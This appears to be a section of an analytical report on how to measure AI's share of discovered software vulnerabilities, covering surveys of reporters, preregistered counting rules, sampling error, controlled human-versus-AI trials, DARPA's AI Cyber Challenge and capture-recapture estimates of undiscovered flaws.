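Researchers conducting a survey would need details of only a few hundred flaws. They should pick flaws at random and then contact whoever reported them. Picking reporters at random would give a different answer. Suppose nine people report one flaw each without AI, and one company reports eleven that its AI found. Only 10 per cent of the reporters used AI, but AI found 55 per cent of the flaws. Many records name nobody, so researchers would have to ask the issuers of those records to forward their questions.

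Researchers would do better to ask bug reporters what happened than whether AI "found" the flaw. The reporters could say who chose the code, who or what first noticed the problem, who confirmed it and who wrote the report. Researchers could then apply a strict, middle or loose definition of "found by AI" to the same answers.

Some people will not reply. Suppose the researchers ask about each of 400 flaws and get 280 answers, and that AI found the flaw in 168 of those cases, or 60 per cent. If AI found none of the other 120, its share of the whole sample is 42 per cent (168 / 400). If it found all of them, its share is 72 per cent (288 / 400). Getting some of the missing replies would narrow this range, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not.

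Others will give false answers, which is why the survey needs audits. The researchers could ask a random selection of respondents for chat logs or notes from the time of the discovery. Suppose they check 40 of the 112 answers that credit a person and learn that AI had really found eight of those flaws. If a fifth of all 112 answers are wrong in this way, AI found about 22 more flaws than people admitted, and its share of the answers rises to

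(168 + 22) / 280 = 68 per cent.

People who hid their use of AI may refuse to show their logs, so the researchers should also report how many refused. People have less reason to lie to an outsider who asks after the flaw is public and promises not to name them. The curl project asked about AI when it was about to judge people's reports, and they soon stopped admitting to using it.

Auditors should choose cases at random, because even a large audit can mislead otherwise. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms judged 90.8 per cent of the Anthropic candidates they had reviewed by May 2026 to be real. But the most serious candidates were reviewed first, so that rate is a poor guide to the other 21,119. A random sample of 200 would have given the rate for all the candidates to within about seven percentage points.

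### Rules fixed in advance

Even with perfect information about finders, someone has to decide which flaws to count. Suppose a company can choose among three rules for the finder, two ways of dating a flaw, two severity cut-offs and two ways of sharing credit. It can calculate

3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24

shares from one list of flaws and publish the highest. To prevent this, researchers can publish their rules before the period begins, as medical researchers register a trial before they recruit patients.

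The rules for counting should name the projects covered, including any where AI turns out to find nothing, and use the date of the project's own advisory to decide whether a bug falls within the period. It is best to use the maintainers' severity ratings and report the share separately for each level. If several people report the same flaw, the earliest report could get the credit, with a second figure that splits the credit among them for comparison.

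Chance still affects the result. Suppose that in the long run AI is first on 70 per cent of a project's vulnerabilities, and the project discloses 30 in the chosen period. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.16,

or 16 percentage points either way. The share for that period could easily be anywhere from 54 to 86 per cent. A rise from 60 to 75 per cent between two such periods might mean nothing.

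| Vulnerabilities counted | Margin of error if the true share is 70% |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 323 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Few open-source projects disclose 323 vulnerabilities in a year, so a precise figure would have to combine many projects. The margins of error are also too small if one company's search produced a large part of the list, as with OpenSSL's January release. There is no sampling error if someone knows who found every flaw in a period and only wants to describe that period. The margin matters when people use one period to predict the next or to compare two projects.

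### Testing people and AI on the same code

Even a better count of who found each bug first would favour whoever searched most. To compare recall, the share of existing bugs that each searcher finds, organisers need to control the search. They could give the same fixed version of a program to several human teams and several AI systems, and let each search separately with the same budget. They need several of each because one unusually good team could decide the result. Other teams could combine people and AI, as many researchers now do.

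The budgets can be equal in money or in time, and this choice may decide who wins. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on AnonVul, a set of 132 real flaws in how applications enforce their own rules, such as who may act as whom. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. At an assumed $100 an hour, $5 would buy three minutes of a human researcher's time, while 20 minutes would cost about $33. Running the comparison at several budgets and reporting all the results would be fairest.

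A larger budget may not help much. When Yang and colleagues raised the limits for a set of difficult flaws, only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. They list all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts as blocked, so organisers also need a rule for failures that may not reflect skill.

The AI may also have seen the flaws in its training data. Yang and colleagues removed product names and other clues from the software to make published flaws harder to recognise. Restoring the clues for 20 of the flaws raised the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent. A trial on an old version of curl or OpenSSL would therefore partly measure recall of published flaws. Using code whose flaws are still unknown avoids this, but leaves no list of correct answers to check the results against.

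After the search, the organisers would pool all the findings and have an editor rewrite them in the same plain style so that the judges couldn't guess the source from the wording. Simecek and colleagues hid the model's identity from the judge in HoF-Bench, but that judge was an AI that compared findings with known flaws. The project's maintainers would be better judges of new flaws.

The judges also need to agree on what counts as one flaw. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares AI tools with Snyk Code, a static analyser, on 108 known vulnerabilities. Snyk Code found ten that no other tool in the main comparison found. When the scoring let one finding count for two related flaws, that number fell to five.

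Suppose that in such a trial the people find 12 confirmed flaws and the AI finds 30, with six on both lists. The pool then contains 12 + 30 − 6 = 36 flaws, of which people find 33 per cent and AI finds 83 per cent. These percentages are upper limits on recall, because the pool leaves out every flaw that both sides missed. If the program contains 100 flaws, recall is 12 per cent for people and 30 per cent for AI. In either case AI finds two and a half times as many flaws as people on the same budget, so the organisers can compare the two sides without knowing the total.

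### Planted flaws

Contest organisers can know the total number of flaws in a program if they put them there themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, AI systems from seven teams searched open-source programs for 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written for the contest. The systems ran without human help. Each team had the same budget, up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models.

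The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the previous year's semi-final, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had to correct even the number of planted flaws, from 70 to 63. The original total would have made the result 77 per cent.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, tested how many of the planted flaws could be found without AI. They ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, more than half, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed.

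The contest made the search easier in other ways. For 30 of the flaws, the systems received a code change of at most 1,407 lines that contained the flaw. The organisers intended some of the other flaws to test repairs, so they did not try to make them hard to find. Other features of the contest made the score understate the systems' skill. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crippled two of the systems for the rest of the final.

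Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because the people who write them imitate familiar mistakes and must be able to prove that each flaw works. Real flaws in mature software have also escaped years of review and fuzzing, which planted flaws have not gone through. A few planted flaws in the final were backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag". Some planted flaws were unusually hard, however, and every system missed one that was behind several steps of encryption.

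We can make a rough check with the real flaws that the systems found along the way. DARPA announced 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. If the systems had found real flaws as often as planted ones, the software would have contained only

25 / 0.86 = 29

real flaws. The final used code from 24 projects, including curl, which confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 alone, and Wireshark, where AISLE has listed sixteen. This comparison is unfair to the systems in some ways. They had to trigger each flaw through a supplied test program, in curl they were checking particular code changes, and some of the later flaws may be new. But the gap is so large that their recall for real flaws was almost certainly well below 86 per cent.

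No human team took part in the final, so its results cannot show whether AI finds more bugs than people do. Organisers could add human teams to a similar contest and still know the total number of bugs.

### Estimating the flaws that everyone missed

For real software, researchers can estimate the total number of bugs from the overlap between two searches. Biologists count frogs in a pond this way, by marking and releasing one catch and later checking how many of a second catch have marks. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* recounts that about a decade ago the security expert Dan Geer applied this method, called capture-recapture, to hidden vulnerabilities. Software engineers had already used it to estimate how many defects their inspections missed.

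If one searcher finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂ and both find *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In the invented trial, people found 12 flaws, AI found 30 and six were on both lists. AI found half of the people's flaws (6 of 12). If it also found half of all the flaws in the program, its 30 must be half the total:

*N* = 12 × 30 / 6 = 60.

The pool has 36 of an estimated 60 flaws, so neither people nor AI found the other 24. People would have found 20 per cent of the estimated total and AI 50 per cent.

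This works only if the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has ten obvious flaws that both sides always find, and 90 obscure ones that each side has a 10 per cent chance of finding. On average, each side finds 19 flaws, 10.9 of which the other side also finds, and the formula gives a total of about 33 instead of 100. The estimate is too low because the obvious flaws increase the overlap, which makes the searches look more complete than they are.

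The estimate can also be too high. Suppose AI finds 40 per cent of a program's 50 memory errors and 10 per cent of its 50 permission errors, and for people the rates are reversed. Each group finds 25 flaws, but only four of these are the same, so the formula gives a total of 156 flaws when there are really 100.

### Echo's test of three models

An estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao extends the idea to three or more searchers. If most flaws have a single finder and few have two, there are probably many that nobody found. Let *k* be the number of searchers, *D* the number of different flaws they found, *f*₁ the number that exactly one searcher found, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. Then

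*N* = *D* + ((*k* − 1) / *k*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security, published suitable numbers in November 2026. As Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports, Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness. It then reduced their 446 findings to 121 potential issues by removing duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker could not reach. Exactly one model found 100 of these issues, two models found 20, and all three found one. The estimate is

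121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) = 288.

The three models together would then have missed 167 issues, or 58 per cent of the total.

If there were 288 issues and each model had a 17 per cent chance of finding each one, we would expect about 100 issues with one finder, 20 with two and one with three, which is very close to the observed counts. But mixtures of easy and hard issues could produce similar counts, and a single issue found by all three models is too little evidence to rule them out.

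AnonVul provides a better test of the estimator because the total is known. The six AI systems found 63 of its 132 flaws, of which 20 had one finder and 13 had two. Chao's formula gives

63 + (5/6) × 20² / (2 × 13) = 76.

It implies that the systems missed 13 flaws, but they missed 69. The flaws varied widely in how hard they were to find. If they had all been equally hard, the same number of successes would have left only about 32 flaws that every system missed. HoF-Bench has a similar spread. With the briefing, 21 of its 95 flaws were found by every model and 11 were found by none. Chao's formula gives roughly a lower limit when difficulty varies like this, so Echo's 288 could be much too low.

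Invalid issues have the opposite effect. If one model reports a flaw that isn't real, the other models are unlikely to report it too, so it counts as an issue with one finder. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where an error in reading an animal's DNA creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

Echo did not confirm all 121 issues. It sent 55 that the models had rated High or Critical to automated proof-of-concept testing, which confirmed 31 at High severity. Some of the other 24 may be real but less serious. The remaining 66 apparently had no such test, and the maintainers had yet to finish with the reports. For comparison, Palo Alto Networks had a false positive rate of about 30 per cent when it used frontier models on its own products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires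 human intervention* (2026). If 30 of Echo's 100 single-finder issues are invalid, the estimate becomes

91 + (2/3) × 70² / (2 × 20) = 173.

Removing a quarter of the issues thus lowers the estimated total by 40 per cent. Missed duplicates would lower it almost as much. If each of ten pairs of single-finder issues is really one flaw described in different words, the estimate falls to 182.

An Echo researcher concluded that the models find "almost entirely different" things. SRLabs also found that several models together covered far more than any one of them. But part of the difference could be chance. In a test by Snyk, nearly half of the problems that only AI models reported appeared in just one of five identical scans, so two runs of the same model would also overlap only partly. To find out how much the models differ, Echo could compare the overlap between two models with the overlap between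 two runs of one model.

The test also compared searches with unequal budgets. Mythos had the most validated findings, but its search cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. Because all three searchers were AI models, the estimate leaves out any flaw that no current model can recognise. A human team's list would include some of those.

### What would have stayed hidden without AI

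The best way to measure what AI adds would be to choose at random who gets it. Mosk's comparison was not randomized, because Anthropic chose which firms got Mythos. It also did not compare AI with no AI, because the firms without Mythos still had weaker AI tools.

An AI company with a free scanning service for open-source projects could use a lottery to pick half of the applicants for scans now and scan the other half a year later. If the company cannot scan everyone at once, nobody loses out. Mosk cites a precedent in ordinary programming. Three field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter.

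Suppose 400 projects enter the lottery, and over the year those with scans disclose an average of 12 vulnerabilities each, while those still waiting disclose 5. Then 7 of the 12, or 58 per cent, would not have been disclosed that year without the service. The researchers should count vulnerabilities from all sources, since people would have reported some of the flaws the scans found anyway.

The waiting projects would still get reports from outsiders who use AI. For a project like curl, where every recent report involved AI, the lottery would measure the effect of adding one more service. Nobody can now assemble a group of well-known projects that haven't been examined with AI. Outside researchers might also move from the scanned projects to the waiting ones, just as Mosk found they moved away from firms with Mythos. That would raise the waiting projects' totals and make the scans seem less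 useful than they are.

Older rediscovery rates can serve as a rough baseline because they come from a time before AI searched much code. At the RAND study's 5.7 per cent a year, the fraction of AI's current finds still hidden after five years without AI would be

(1 − 0.057)⁵ = 75 per cent.

At Herr and colleagues' rate of 15 to 20 per cent, it would be only 33 to 44 per cent. A flaw that has already survived for 25 years would probably have stayed hidden longer than either rate suggests. In DARPA's contest, by contrast, maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 real flaws at about the same time as the AI systems.

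Flaws that people find later can also show what AI missed. Researchers would record the exact version of the code before a scan and store a dated copy of the AI's findings afterwards. When a person working without AI reported a flaw that was already in that version, the researchers would check whether the AI's list included it. If people report 20 such flaws and the list contains 12, the AI's recall is about 60 per cent for the kinds of flaw that people find.

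Once the maintainers fix the flaws that the AI found, later reports will consist mostly of flaws that it missed. The comparison is therefore fair only until the fixes come out, unless people search the old version. It also depends on knowing that the later finder did not use AI, and recording that would be another use for a field in the CVE record.

### A checklist for claims about AI's share

Readers need a lot of context to interpret a figure such as AISLE's claim to have found 13 of OpenSSL's 14 vulnerabilities for 2025. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security* presents the claim as a 93 per cent hit rate.

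| What a claim should make clear | AISLE's 13 of 14 |
|---|---|
| Which question it answers | Who found the flaws first; "hit rate" wrongly suggests recall |
| Which projects it covers and who chose them | OpenSSL, chosen by AISLE |
| Which period it covers and by which date | Identifiers beginning with CVE-2025; by publication date, AISLE found three of six |
| Who decided what was a vulnerability | OpenSSL's maintainers |
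| How much of the search the AI did | All of it, according to AISLE; OpenSSL's credits name only people |
| How it treats shared credit | AISLE counts a shared find in full; splitting the credit gives 12.67 of 14, or 90 per cent |
| How much each side searched | AISLE searched from late summer 2025; nobody knows how much others did |
| How uncertain the share is | No margin of error, and the usual one would not apply because one company's search produced nearly all the flaws |

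The claim is strong on who judged the flaws, and shared credit hardly affects it. Its main weaknesses are the choice of period and the lack of information about other people's searches. A more careful version would be that OpenSSL credits AISLE's employees on 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers, after a search that AISLE says its AI system carried out.
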